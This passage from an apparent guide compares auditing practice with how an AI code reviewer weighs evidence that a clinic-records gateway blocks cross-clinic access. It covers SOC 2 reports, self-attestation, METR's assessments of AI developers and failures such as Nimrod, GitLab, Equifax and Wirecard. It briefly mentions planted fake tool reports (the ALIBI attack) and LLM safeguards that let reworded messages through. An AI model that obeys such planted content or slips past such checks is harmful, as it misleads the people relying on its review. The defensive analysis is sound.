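NIST's two reporting labels for a requirement, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied", are less precise than the three verdicts in Zhao and colleagues' method. Ross and Pillitteri explain that the second label can mean the assessor found a possible problem or couldn't get enough information. An assessor who uses it for the gateway should say which applies, since the clinics would respond to them very differently.

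### What auditors may take on trust

Auditing standards don't require auditors to check everything. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in document authentication, and they may use a document without first proving that it is genuine. But if something suggests that the document may be fake, or that someone has secretly changed its terms, they should adjust their tests and consider the effect on the rest of the audit.

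The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt with few changes. Its older standard on fraud, ISA 240, said that auditors "may accept records and documents as genuine" unless they had reason to believe otherwise. *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025) omits that sentence and applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

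Under the revised standard, auditors must still investigate signs of forgery they come across, but they don't have to design tests to find them. These signs include duplicated serial numbers, unexpected fonts, missing information and a last-edited date later than the document's supposed completion date. An auditor who notices one might confirm the document directly with the third party, consult an expert or use software that checks authenticity.

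The IAASB staff's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) explains that the sentence was redundant and risked undermining the duty to investigate. The general principle stayed in ISA 200, which sets out an auditor's overall objectives. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), accounting firms and professional bodies generally wanted to keep the sentence because removing it might seem to widen their duties, while regulators generally wanted the principle removed from ISA 200 as well. The board left the question of changing ISA 200 to a later project. It also rejected a proposal to require a "suspicious mindset", which might have blurred the line between an ordinary audit and a forensic one.

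That later project has now produced a proposal. In August 2026, the IAASB (2026) published drafts of three standards, including ISA 500 on audit evidence, with comments due by 15 December. A summary by Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), lists the main changes:

- The wording about accepting records as genuine would disappear from ISA 200 too.
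- Auditors would have to evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable, where they now have to consider it.
- They would judge reliability by whichever of five attributes matter in the circumstances: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility.
- They would have to support that judgement by testing the controls over the information or by other procedures.

Even then, auditors wouldn't need to consider the authenticity of every record. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the last quarter of 2027. The board proposes to allow at least 18 months after approval, so the standards are unlikely to apply to periods beginning before the spring of 2029.

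The draft also treats information as audit evidence only after an auditor has applied audit procedures to it. This distinction is useful for an AI auditor, which receives notes, comments and code together as text. Under this definition, the sentence about the gateway is only information until the reviewer assesses it, for example by finding out who wrote it and comparing it with the configuration.

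### Ranking the evidence for the gateway claim

The table applies these rules to the claim that version 41 stops one clinic from opening another's files. It lists the evidence from weakest to strongest, although either the logs or the configuration can be the stronger of the two. A "refused test request" is one that the reviewer sends and the gateway blocks.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
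|---|---|---|
| Architecture note | What its writer planned or believed | Whether anyone built the check, and whether it still exists |
| Engineer's answer | What someone close to the system believes now | Whether the engineer looked, and at which version |
| Running configuration | Which rules are in force and which routes they cover | Whether the rules work as intended, and whether requests can avoid the gateway |
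| Gateway's logs | How the gateway treated past requests | Requests that never reached it, and routes without traffic |
| Refused test request | That the gateway blocked this request at this time | Other accounts, routes, dates and versions |

In AS 2201's terms, the note is closer to an answer to an inquiry than to a document for inspection. Inspection provides good evidence when the records come from the control's operation, but the note only states that the control exists, so a reviewer who treats it as a document to inspect could easily overrate it. The engineer's answer is a little better because it is current and, unlike with the note, the reviewer can follow up with questions such as "Which rule does that?" The note and the answer together still aren't enough to support the claim.

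The configuration is the first item that could show how the check is designed and that someone has put it in place. The reviewer should read it from the running gateway if possible, since a file sent by the team might be a draft or an old version. The reviewer should also look for evidence against the claim. The revised ISA 240 requires auditors to respond to fraud risks with tests that don't favour evidence for management's position, and this approach is useful even when nobody suspects fraud. A reviewer who searches only for a rule that mentions clinics may find one and overlook the exception for file downloads three lines below it.

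Logs are better than the configuration for showing whether the check has run on existing routes, but the configuration is more informative for the new download route, which has had no traffic. A log with no refusals is ambiguous, because perhaps nobody tried to open another clinic's file. Forty logged refusals for mismatched clinics would be much stronger evidence, if the reviewer has tested the log's accuracy.

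The test request is the most direct evidence, but a refusal is easy to misread. An expired test account would also get one, and so might a request to a route that the team hasn't released yet. The reviewer therefore needs a small set of requests, sent with permission and using invented patients, ideally to a test copy of the system that has the same configuration:

1. An account at clinic A requests a file that belongs to clinic A. This should succeed.
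2. The same account requests a file that belongs to clinic B. The gateway should refuse and record the reason.
3. A program on the internal network requests the clinic B file directly from the records service. This should fail.

If the first request succeeds and the second fails, the clinic check is the likely reason, and the reviewer can confirm this in the gateway's log. If either the second or the third succeeds, the rewritten claim is wrong. If all three turn out as expected, the reviewer has good evidence that the safeguard is in place for these requests, but not that it will still be there after the next update. Results from a test copy depend on how closely the copy matches the running system.

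The gateway team might refuse to allow the test. *Conforming Amendments to Other Standards arising from SA 315 (Revised)* (2023), a set of changes to Indian auditing standards, treats missing information as evidence in some cases, such as when management refuses to provide a requested statement. In an example from the IAASB's revised fraud standard, managers made it difficult to reach records and staff. The lead auditor judged that they might be concealing fraud and reminded the team not to accept evidence that was less than persuasive. But a hospital supplier can have good reasons to keep an AI agent from probing a system that holds patient records. The reviewer should report the refusal and the reason given, and treat the claim as undecidable unless other evidence settles it.

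### Where financial audit is a poor guide

Financial auditors can choose among these tests because they can question staff, request records and watch people work. An AI code reviewer often can't do any of this. In the download case, it can inspect files but can't test or observe the gateway. Telling such a reviewer to prefer reperformance won't help unless someone gives it access to a test system or runs the test for it.

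A financial auditor usually examines a period in which the controls have already operated. A code reviewer has to decide before release, so it can ask for at most a test now and monitoring later.

Financial audits also tolerate some errors. They aim for reasonable assurance about the accounts as a whole, and the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective even if it sometimes deviates from its design. This tolerance makes sense when a few missed signatures probably won't distort the accounts. It is less suitable for a gateway that faces attackers, because an attacker can look for a single unprotected route and use it thousands of times.

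The limited duty to authenticate documents also transfers badly. Several of the warning signs in ISA 240, such as odd logos and fonts, don't exist in plain text. Anyone who can propose a change to a repository can add an official-sounding note or, as in the ALIBI attack, a fake tool report. Some signs do have equivalents, such as the note arriving in the same pull request as the unprotected handler. If the repository's history shows this, the reviewer should ask who wrote the note and what they based it on.

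Auditors generally expect automated controls to carry less risk than manual ones if the company manages its IT well. A fixed gateway rule fits this expectation because it should treat identical requests the same way until someone changes it. A safeguard that relies on a language model may be less consistent. If a model decides which emails need human approval, it might stop a message once and let a slightly reworded copy through, so one successful test provides much less evidence than it would for a fixed rule. The AUASB notes that the IAASB's draft of ISA 330 includes guidance on how emerging technologies might affect the consistency of automated controls.

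Reperformance by an AI may also be less independent than it looks. If the same model did the original review, it may miss the same fault again. This could be common, since the same product wrote and reviewed the code in most of the AI-reviewed agent pull requests that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted. Sending a test request avoids much of this problem because the gateway's response doesn't depend on how the model reads the code, although the model can still choose the wrong requests.

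The ranking of evidence comes from professional judgement. The PCAOB qualifies it with "in general" and "ordinarily", and neither of its standards gives error rates. The standards suggest that a configuration file usually deserves more weight than an engineer's answer, but not how much more. Estimating that would require collecting cases in which engineers and configuration files both described the same safeguard, then checking how often each was wrong.

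## When another party's attestation can be relied on

Suppose the gateway team works for a hosting company, which runs the gateway for the software firm that makes the records service. The hosting company doesn't let customers probe its machines, so the team refuses to let the reviewer send its test requests. The software firm sends the reviewer an outside auditor's report instead. Such a report is an attestation, a formal statement by an organisation or an outside assessor that something meets a set of requirements.

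Relying on attestations saves customers from repeating the same tests. If 500 customers each tested the same 80 controls, at the 16 hours per control in KPMG's survey, they would spend 640,000 hours a year. One assessor could do the same tests in 1,280 hours and write a report they could all read. Separate testing would also require the supplier to give 500 outside groups access to its systems, which is a security risk. And an assessor who spends weeks with a supplier can interview staff and sample records that customers never see. An AI reviewer that rejected every attestation would have to leave most questions about outside services undecided.

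The reviewer still has to work out whether a given attestation answers its question.

### What a SOC 2 report covers

Suppliers of online services often offer a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, which follows rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* explains that the supplier's management first describes its system and asserts that the controls meet the AICPA's criteria, and an accounting firm then examines whether that is right. The examination always covers security, and the supplier decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

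In a Type 1 report, the auditor concludes whether, on one date, management had described the system fairly and designed its controls suitably. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also concludes whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six to twelve months, and lists each test with its result. If an approval step was off for a week in March, a Type 1 auditor who looked in April would miss it, but a Type 2 auditor might catch it if the sample included that week.

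Australian auditors have a similar choice under the AUASB's *ASAE 3150 Assurance Engagements on Controls* (2022), which lets them report on controls' design and implementation at a date, or on their design and operation over a period. The AUASB warns that a report on design alone may mislead if the controls are already running, and that readers may mistake a report on implementation for assurance about operation. A supplier can have an innocent reason for the narrower report, such as having only just introduced the control. But a reviewer who gets a Type 1 report on a service that has run unchanged for five years should ask whether a Type 2 report exists.

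### Who issued it and what they found

The supplier chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for their financial audits, so payment alone isn't a warning sign. It is more worrying if the auditor advised on the design of the controls or helped put them in place. Under the Australian standard, an auditor who has done either will probably have to turn the work down.

The reviewer can also check whether anyone inspects the auditor. According to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), another firm must review each enrolled accounting firm's work every three years. But a new firm's first review is ordinarily not due until 18 months after it enrols. Pearlman points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that customers may take "enrolled" as a mark of quality before anyone has reviewed the firm's work. The reviewer should therefore ask for the result of the last peer review.

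The auditor next checks the name of the system and the dates, and reads both literally. A large supplier may have separate reports for its payroll and records products, or may leave a data centre it bought last year out of a report.

A Type 2 report can contain a favourable opinion and still list exceptions, which are tests that a control failed. Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a study guide for accountants, suggests weighing an exception by its nature, cause, frequency and severity, the population it came from and its effect on the criterion. Suppose the auditor checked 25 people who had left the supplier and found that two kept their access too long. That is 8% of the sample, but even if the true rate were 23%, about one random sample of this size in 20 would contain two failures or fewer. The reviewer also needs to know whose access it was, since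 a former engineer's administrator account could be used to do far more damage than a former receptionist's email login.

Only the full attestation report describes the tests and any failures in detail. The AUASB notes that these details could undermine a supplier's security, so suppliers usually restrict who can read the full report and publish a short version. A reviewer who has only the short version can't tell whether the auditor found any exceptions.

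### Carve-outs and the customer's own duties

Most suppliers depend on other suppliers, which auditors call subservice organisations. A common example is a cloud provider that hosts the supplier's software. The auditor tests the relevant controls at both companies under the inclusive method, and leaves out the provider's controls under the carve-out method. The supplier's management chooses the method, according to a comparison table on the US Department of Labor's website (2022).

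HBS's *SOC Reporting Controls of Subservice Organization* explains that a supplier using a carve-out must still monitor its provider, and that the auditor includes this monitoring in the examination. In practice, though, monitoring may mean that someone at the supplier reads the provider's SOC report once a year. The audit firm Schellman recommends checking whether that report has a favourable opinion, whether its exceptions affect the service, and whether the supplier does what the provider expects of its customers.

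Those expectations are called complementary user entity controls. A supplier assumes its customers will operate these safeguards, and its own safeguards don't achieve their purpose without them. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* explains that a supplier must list them under either method, and that after a carve-out it must also list the controls it assumes its provider will operate. For example, the records service might assume that each clinic closes the accounts of staff who leave. If a clinic forgets, a former nurse can still log in and open that clinic's files. This could happen even if every control the auditor tested worked perfectly, because the gateway would find a valid login and the right clinic.

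An audit report doesn't cover the time between the end of the audit period and the day someone relies on the report. Suppliers often fill this gap with a bridge letter, in which management states that nothing important has changed. No auditor has tested that statement, so the reviewer should treat it as the supplier's own claim, even when it is attached to an audited report.

### A genuine report that leaves the question open

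The software firm's report, which is invented here, looks good at first:

| Question | What the reviewer finds |
|---|---|
| Who issued it, and who paid? | An accounting firm with a recent, favourable peer review; the software firm paid |
| Which system and period? | The records service, from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 |
| Design only, or operation too? | Both (Type 2) |
| Which exceptions? | Two of 25 leavers kept their access for too long |
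| What does it exclude? | The hosting company's controls, including the gateway |
| What must customers do? | Each clinic must close the accounts of staff who leave |

The reviewer wants to know whether the gateway stops one clinic from opening another's files. The auditor never tested the gateway, because the software firm excluded the hosting company from the audit. The report lists an assumption that "the hosting company admits only authorised requests", but this only restates the architecture note's claim. A careless reader could mistake it for an audit finding because it appears on page 40 of an audited document.

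So the reviewer asks for the hosting company's report. It is also a Type 2 report, covers the same twelve months, and includes the gateway in its scope. The auditor found that the gateway consistently applied the rules installed on it and that no engineer could change a rule without a colleague's approval. But the report lists this duty for customers: "Customers specify the access rules and confirm that they are correct."

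The software firm's auditor and the hosting company's auditor each left the access rules to the other company. Both reports are genuine and both auditors did their jobs, but neither checked whether any rule compares the caller's clinic with the file's owner. Version 41 of the configuration also took effect on 9 November, 40 days after both audit periods ended, so even an inclusive report for those dates couldn't have covered it.

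The reviewer still can't determine whether the claim is true, but the reports have narrowed what it needs to check. If the gateway reliably applies whatever rules it has, the reviewer mainly needs to read those rules. The reviewer can ask the software firm for the rules it specified and the hosting company for version 41, which is now running, then compare the two. It would still need the network rules to tell whether requests can avoid the gateway.

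### How an ISO 27001 certificate differs

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To meet it, an organisation must identify its risks, choose controls for them, check its own performance and correct what goes wrong. A certification body audits this management system and issues a certificate, which is normally valid for three years, with lighter audits during that time.

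| Document | Who reaches the conclusion | Time covered | What a customer can usually read |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Accounting firm | One date | Opinion, system description and controls |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Accounting firm | A stated period | The same, plus each test and its result |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Certification body | Three years, if later audits go well | Scope and dates |
| Self-assessment | The organisation itself | Usually one date | Often only a score or a statement |

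The certificate is good evidence that the organisation has a working process for managing security, but weak evidence about any one safeguard, because it is a page or two long and contains no tests or exceptions. The reviewer should ask for the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the organisation has chosen and its reasons for leaving out others in the standard. That document might show that the hosting company restricts access to information, but it almost certainly won't show that the gateway compares clinics.

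### The allegations about Delve

All this assumes that the assessor did the work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver challenged that assumption for reports obtained through Delve, a US start-up that sells software for preparing SOC 2 and similar audits. DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) alleges that the company produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for firms that "rubber stamp reports", and skipped major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds that the writer accused Delve of generating identical reports, and that several clients said they were moving to rival platforms.

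Delve disputed the allegations and attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. According to a timeline from Infinity Compliance, it also argued it had "never signed an audit report" and compared itself to tax preparation software, which helps people fill in a return but doesn't audit them. On 3 April, it said an internal investigation had found evidence of a breach by someone posing as a customer. The next day, Delve confirmed it had parted ways with its backer, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator (also reported in The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026). A co-founder apologised for operational gaps during rapid growth and offered every customer a free repeat audit.

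The split, the apology and the offer are on record, but they don't establish fraud. In May, Chio (2026) noted in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* that Delve denied the allegations and that they remained unproven.

A reviewer can't settle that dispute, but it can apply the same test to any report. Similar wording is weak evidence of fabrication, since auditors use templates for legal language and common controls. Two unrelated companies are much less likely to share the same risk assessment, sample sizes or results. Under AICPA guidance from May 2026, described in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, peer reviewers who see signs of trouble may compare about five of a firm's SOC 2 engagements. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the work fails professional standards, because the auditor hasn't responded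 to each client's own risks. An AI auditor with access to many suppliers' reports could make the same comparison in minutes.

If a report came through Delve, the reviewer has no basis for calling it false. The reviewer should find out which accounting firm signed it, ask whether the supplier has taken up the repeat audit, and request some of the original evidence.

### When the organisation attests to itself

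Some attestations involve no outside assessor. US defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information had to implement 110 NIST security requirements by the end of 2017. Ross and Pillitteri's guide helps assessors check a later version of these requirements. By bidding for a contract, a company represented that it would implement the 110 requirements, and the Defense Department mostly accepted this without checking.

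In July 2019, the department's inspector general published *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks and Systems*. The auditors examined nine contractors and found that they did not consistently implement the requirements. Basic failings included weak passwords, missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and known vulnerabilities that staff had not fixed. The auditors also found that contracting offices had no process for verifying a company's security before awarding a contract. Nine contractors are too few to estimate an industry-wide failure rate, but the audit showed that a contractor could make the required statement and win work without anyone checking the statement against its network.

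The department then asked for more detail. From late 2020, contractors had to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and submit the result. The score was still the contractor's own claim, even though a number looks more objective than a promise. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired told it that the real score was −142. According to the US Justice Department, MORSECORP corrected the figure only in June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena, and agreed in 2025 to pay $4.6 million in a settlement.

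Under the US Department of Defense's current scheme, Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the amount of outside checking depends on how sensitive the information is. Companies with less sensitive information assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Companies with more sensitive information must meet 110 requirements. Some of their contracts accept a self-assessment, and others require a certificate from an accredited outside assessor, renewed every three years. A senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. The department began putting these terms into contracts on 10 November 2025, and its rules scheduled wider use of outside certificates from 10 November 2026.

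In December 2026, two contractors can both truthfully claim "Level 2" status even if only one has had an outside assessment. The official status distinguishes "Level 2 (Self)" from "Level 2 (C3PAO)", which indicates outside certification, so an AI auditor should record the whole label.

A self-assessment still has some value. Someone has at least gone through the requirements, and an official who knowingly signs a false statement to the government takes a legal risk. A low score is also quite persuasive, since a company has little reason to invent its own failures.

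### Outside assessors of AI developers

Developers of advanced AI make many claims about safeguards on systems that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish all its safety evidence because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The public can therefore rely on either the company's word or an assessor who has had access inside the company.

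In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given such access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. These terms are better than earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier METR assessment of an Anthropic document, was based on that document alone. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, though it made no redactions.

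METR's first big report under closer access concerned the pace of Anthropic's research, not a safeguard, but it shows how redaction works in practice. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, and that METR received no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have been surprising.

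Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this, as the terms allowed, and includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

When a supplier's audit carves out its hosting company, the auditor has not tested the hosting company's controls. By contrast, METR has seen the evidence behind a passage that Anthropic redacts, but readers can't check how METR interpreted it. They can still rely on METR's conclusion, but how much depends on METR's competence and independence, especially when the evidence is ambiguous and another expert might have read it differently.

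Some evidence suggests that the access was useful. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) writes that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two, while in a private version of the same report it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied 1.97. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

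SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that its authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows, and that METR acknowledges strong social ties between some of its staff and AI companies' employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but the no-veto rule doesn't resolve the concern about revocable access, because an assessor who hopes to be invited back may soften a finding even if nobody redacts it. METR's public disagreement is some evidence against such softening, but one mild disagreement can't rule it out.

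OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. As with the clinics' gateway, a favourable report provides no evidence about a safeguard outside the agreed scope. A delay makes it more likely that OpenAI has changed the model or its safeguards by the time someone reads the report. A reader should therefore check when the assessors last had access, and which version they examined, before applying their findings to the model now in use.

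## Safeguards that existed only on paper

Both audit reports on the clinics' system were genuine, but neither auditor had read the gateway's access rules. Paper compliance, where an organisation's documents meet a requirement but its practice doesn't, can arise this way without anyone lying. Official inquiries, and one company's account of its own mistakes, describe other ways it can happen: analysts assume the conclusion they were hired to test, a safeguard runs every day without working, a safeguard lapses without anyone noticing, or someone forges the proof.

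### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe, most likely after an overflow during in-flight refuelling. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the official inquiry and published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The Ministry of Defence already had a safety case for the Nimrod that should have dealt with this danger. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. BAE Systems, a defence manufacturer, and a ministry team wrote the Nimrod's between 2001 and 2005. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

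The regulator of British military flying later listed its errors in the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. Four of them concern the fire:

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects this zone | The zone had neither |
| The hot-air duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews used it routinely throughout flights, to supply extra air conditioning |
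| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling leaks about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 |

The false assurance about fire suppression did more damage than a blank space would have. The Military Aviation Authority points out that such a claim can discourage people from thinking further about the hazard. An analyst who believed the zone had its own extinguisher had less reason to ask how fuel might get in.

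Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seemed. If the fleet had faced a 5% risk each year of a fire like the one that destroyed XV230, it would still have had about a one in five chance of avoiding one for 30 years (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). The risk had also grown, because the aircraft were ageing and the RAF was using them more heavily.

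People who already believed the aircraft was safe didn't check the paperwork carefully. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and the fatal one was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that they had finished the job. The ministry's team signed off BAE's reports without reading them closely and later rated the fatal hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

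A technician could have checked the claim about fire suppression by opening the zone and looking for the equipment. Asking the crews would have shown that the duct stayed hot throughout a flight. But in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave recalls that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site, gave full access to it.

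An AI auditor couldn't have looked inside the aircraft either, but with the whole file it could have counted the open hazards in seconds and refused to treat the summary as a finished analysis. It could also have asked for a drawing or photograph of the fire suppression system, and said it couldn't judge the claim until one arrived.

### GitLab's backups

Engineers at GitLab, which hosts software projects, thought they had working backups. Late on 31 January 2017, one of them mistakenly deleted files on the main database server while trying to repair the standby copy. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but only 4.5 GB of about 300 GB remained, according to the first account GitLab (2017) published the next day.

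A fuller account, GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), lists four procedures for recovering data and explains what had happened to each:

- Every day, a program made a backup of the database and uploaded it to Amazon's storage service. The storage folder turned out to be empty.
- The company took daily snapshots of whole disks in Microsoft's cloud. Staff had switched these on for file servers but not for database servers, because they assumed that the other backups were sufficient.
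- A standby server held a live copy of the database. This was the copy under repair, and an engineer had already wiped it.
- Another daily snapshot supplied a test system with realistic data. It worked, but the last scheduled one was almost 24 hours old.

The folder was empty because the backup program was too old for the database. Each time the program ran, it stopped with an error and sent an email about it, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked the required authentication. Staff got no message whether a backup succeeded or failed, so they could not tell from the lack of messages whether backups were working.

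GitLab recovered most of the data because an engineer had happened to take an extra snapshot by hand, for unrelated work, about six hours before the accident. Copying it back took around 18 hours. The company still lost about six hours of changes, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. It didn't lose the code that users had stored.

Opening the storage folder at any time would have revealed the problem. A test restore, which means rebuilding the database from a backup on a spare machine, would also have caught a backup that existed but was unusable. GitLab explains that nobody tested the procedure because nobody was responsible for it.

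The four safeguards weren't independent, though a reviewer who counted them might reasonably have thought it very unlikely that all would fail together. Staff had left one off because they trusted the others, and the standby copy was most likely to be out of action during the same repairs that put the main database at risk. An AI auditor that reads a list of "layers" should ask which would still work after the accident in question.

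GitLab's remedies included making someone responsible for the safety of its data, automating test restores and publishing a dashboard about its backups. When the post-mortem came out, ten days after the data loss, the dashboard showed that the latest database backups were three days old, and GitLab explained why. This was embarrassing, but the dashboard let outsiders check the company's claims about its backups against a record.

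### Equifax's expired certificate

Equifax, one of the three largest credit-reporting companies in the United States, collects data on people's debts and payments and sells identity checks. Its customers have included the US tax authority, the Social Security Administration and the postal service, according to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. From May to July 2017, attackers stole personal information through an Equifax website where consumers could dispute errors in their records.

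Equifax's policy required staff to install critical security updates within 48 hours. In March 2017, its security team emailed more than 400 people about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a software component that the company's dispute website used. The mailing list was out of date, so the email didn't reach the people responsible for the website, and a scan about a week later also missed the flaw. An auditor who asked for evidence that the policy was in use could have received a genuine email with a clear deadline and a long list of recipients, even though the website was still unpatched.

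Equifax also had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of attack, but it needed a valid digital certificate to read encrypted traffic. BreachExchange's *Attackers Made 9,000 Unauthorized Database Queries in Equifax Hack* quotes GAO's finding that the device was misconfigured and let encrypted traffic pass without inspection because the certificate had expired. The attackers made about 9,000 database queries. If an auditor had asked during that time whether Equifax inspected network traffic, the company would have honestly answered yes.

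Official accounts disagree about how long this lasted. BreachExchange reports GAO's finding that the certificate had expired ten months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) puts the delay in renewing it at 19 months. On either figure, the device had been failing for months before the attackers arrived. This was one of many such lapses, as the committee's staff also found more than 300 expired certificates, 79 of them for monitoring business-critical domains.

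The breach affected 148 million people, or 56% of American adults. Most had never chosen to rely on Equifax's security, because lenders and other companies supply the data. Equifax's security team relied on the device to raise an alarm, and a week without alarms looked normal.

A network administrator finally found the problem during routine equipment checks. A certificate contains its own expiry date, so a short script could have listed every expired one. An auditor could also have arranged to send harmless encrypted traffic that the device should flag, then looked for the alert. This second test is better because it would also catch other faults. The House Oversight Committee describes an "execution gap between IT policy development and operation", and an AI auditor that reads only policies cannot tell whether they were carried out.

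### Wirecard's bank balances

Wirecard's auditors had much the same problem as the reviewer of the download endpoint, although they were checking a bank balance rather than a safeguard. They had documents about something another organisation was supposed to hold.

Wirecard, a German payments company, used partner firms in Asia to handle business in countries where it had no licence. It reported that large sums connected with this business were in accounts controlled by a trustee. Its auditor, EY, accepted bank statements and balance confirmations as evidence. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion probably didn't exist. That was nearly a quarter of its balance sheet, according to Accountancy Age's *EY’s Wirecard audit exposes potential fraud* (2020). Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June, after losing more than $12 billion in market value, according to PYMNTS's *EY Says Wirecard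 Gave False Statements During 2019 Audit*.

Wirecard had said that the money was at OCBC Bank in Singapore and that it moved to the Philippines in 2019. OCBC said that neither Wirecard nor its Singapore trustee had ever had an escrow account there (Fortune, 2020). The Philippine central bank said that the money had never entered the country's financial system, according to DW's *Wirecard committed 'elaborate fraud' say auditors*.

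Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, later told a Munich court how he had produced some of the evidence. He made fake bank statements and balance confirmations in the name of the trustee, Citadelle, which then received them and sent them to EY, according to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). Singapore police have separately charged a man with 14 cases of falsifying documents about Citadelle's accounts. A Munich civil court annulled Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts but, according to BTW Media, did not decide whether particular confirmations were forged. The account of who forged what therefore rests mainly on testimony and charges.

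If Bellenhaus's testimony is right, a Wirecard manager wrote letters to EY that appeared to come from an independent outsider. Under the PCAOB's general preference for outside evidence, EY would have given those letters more weight. The PCAOB's preference for evidence that the auditor obtains directly would have been more useful, because it would have led EY to ask the bank itself. OCBC's statement suggests that it would have given a clear answer.

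EY argued that Wirecard was an elaborate fraud by several parties around the world. This is a serious defence, because routine audits aren't designed to detect fraud by outsiders acting together. German MPs nevertheless commissioned a special investigation by Wambach, Haendel and Mattner (2021), which examined 40,000 emails and EY's working papers. According to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*, the investigators found that EY had missed signs of fraud in the audits for 2014 to 2016 and had relied on executives' verbal assurances on key questions. In the 2018 audit, EY appeared to have verified revenue from the Asian business only indirectly, through confirmations from the partner firms and the trustee. Wirecard's data wasn't detailed enough to check individual transactions.

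Forgery is harder for an AI auditor to catch by reading than any of the other failures, as the experiments by Dai and colleagues with altered records suggest. In the download case, the equivalent of a forged confirmation would be a configuration file that the gateway team edited before sending. This gives the auditor one more reason to fetch the file from the gateway itself.

### Why organisations keep safeguards they don't use

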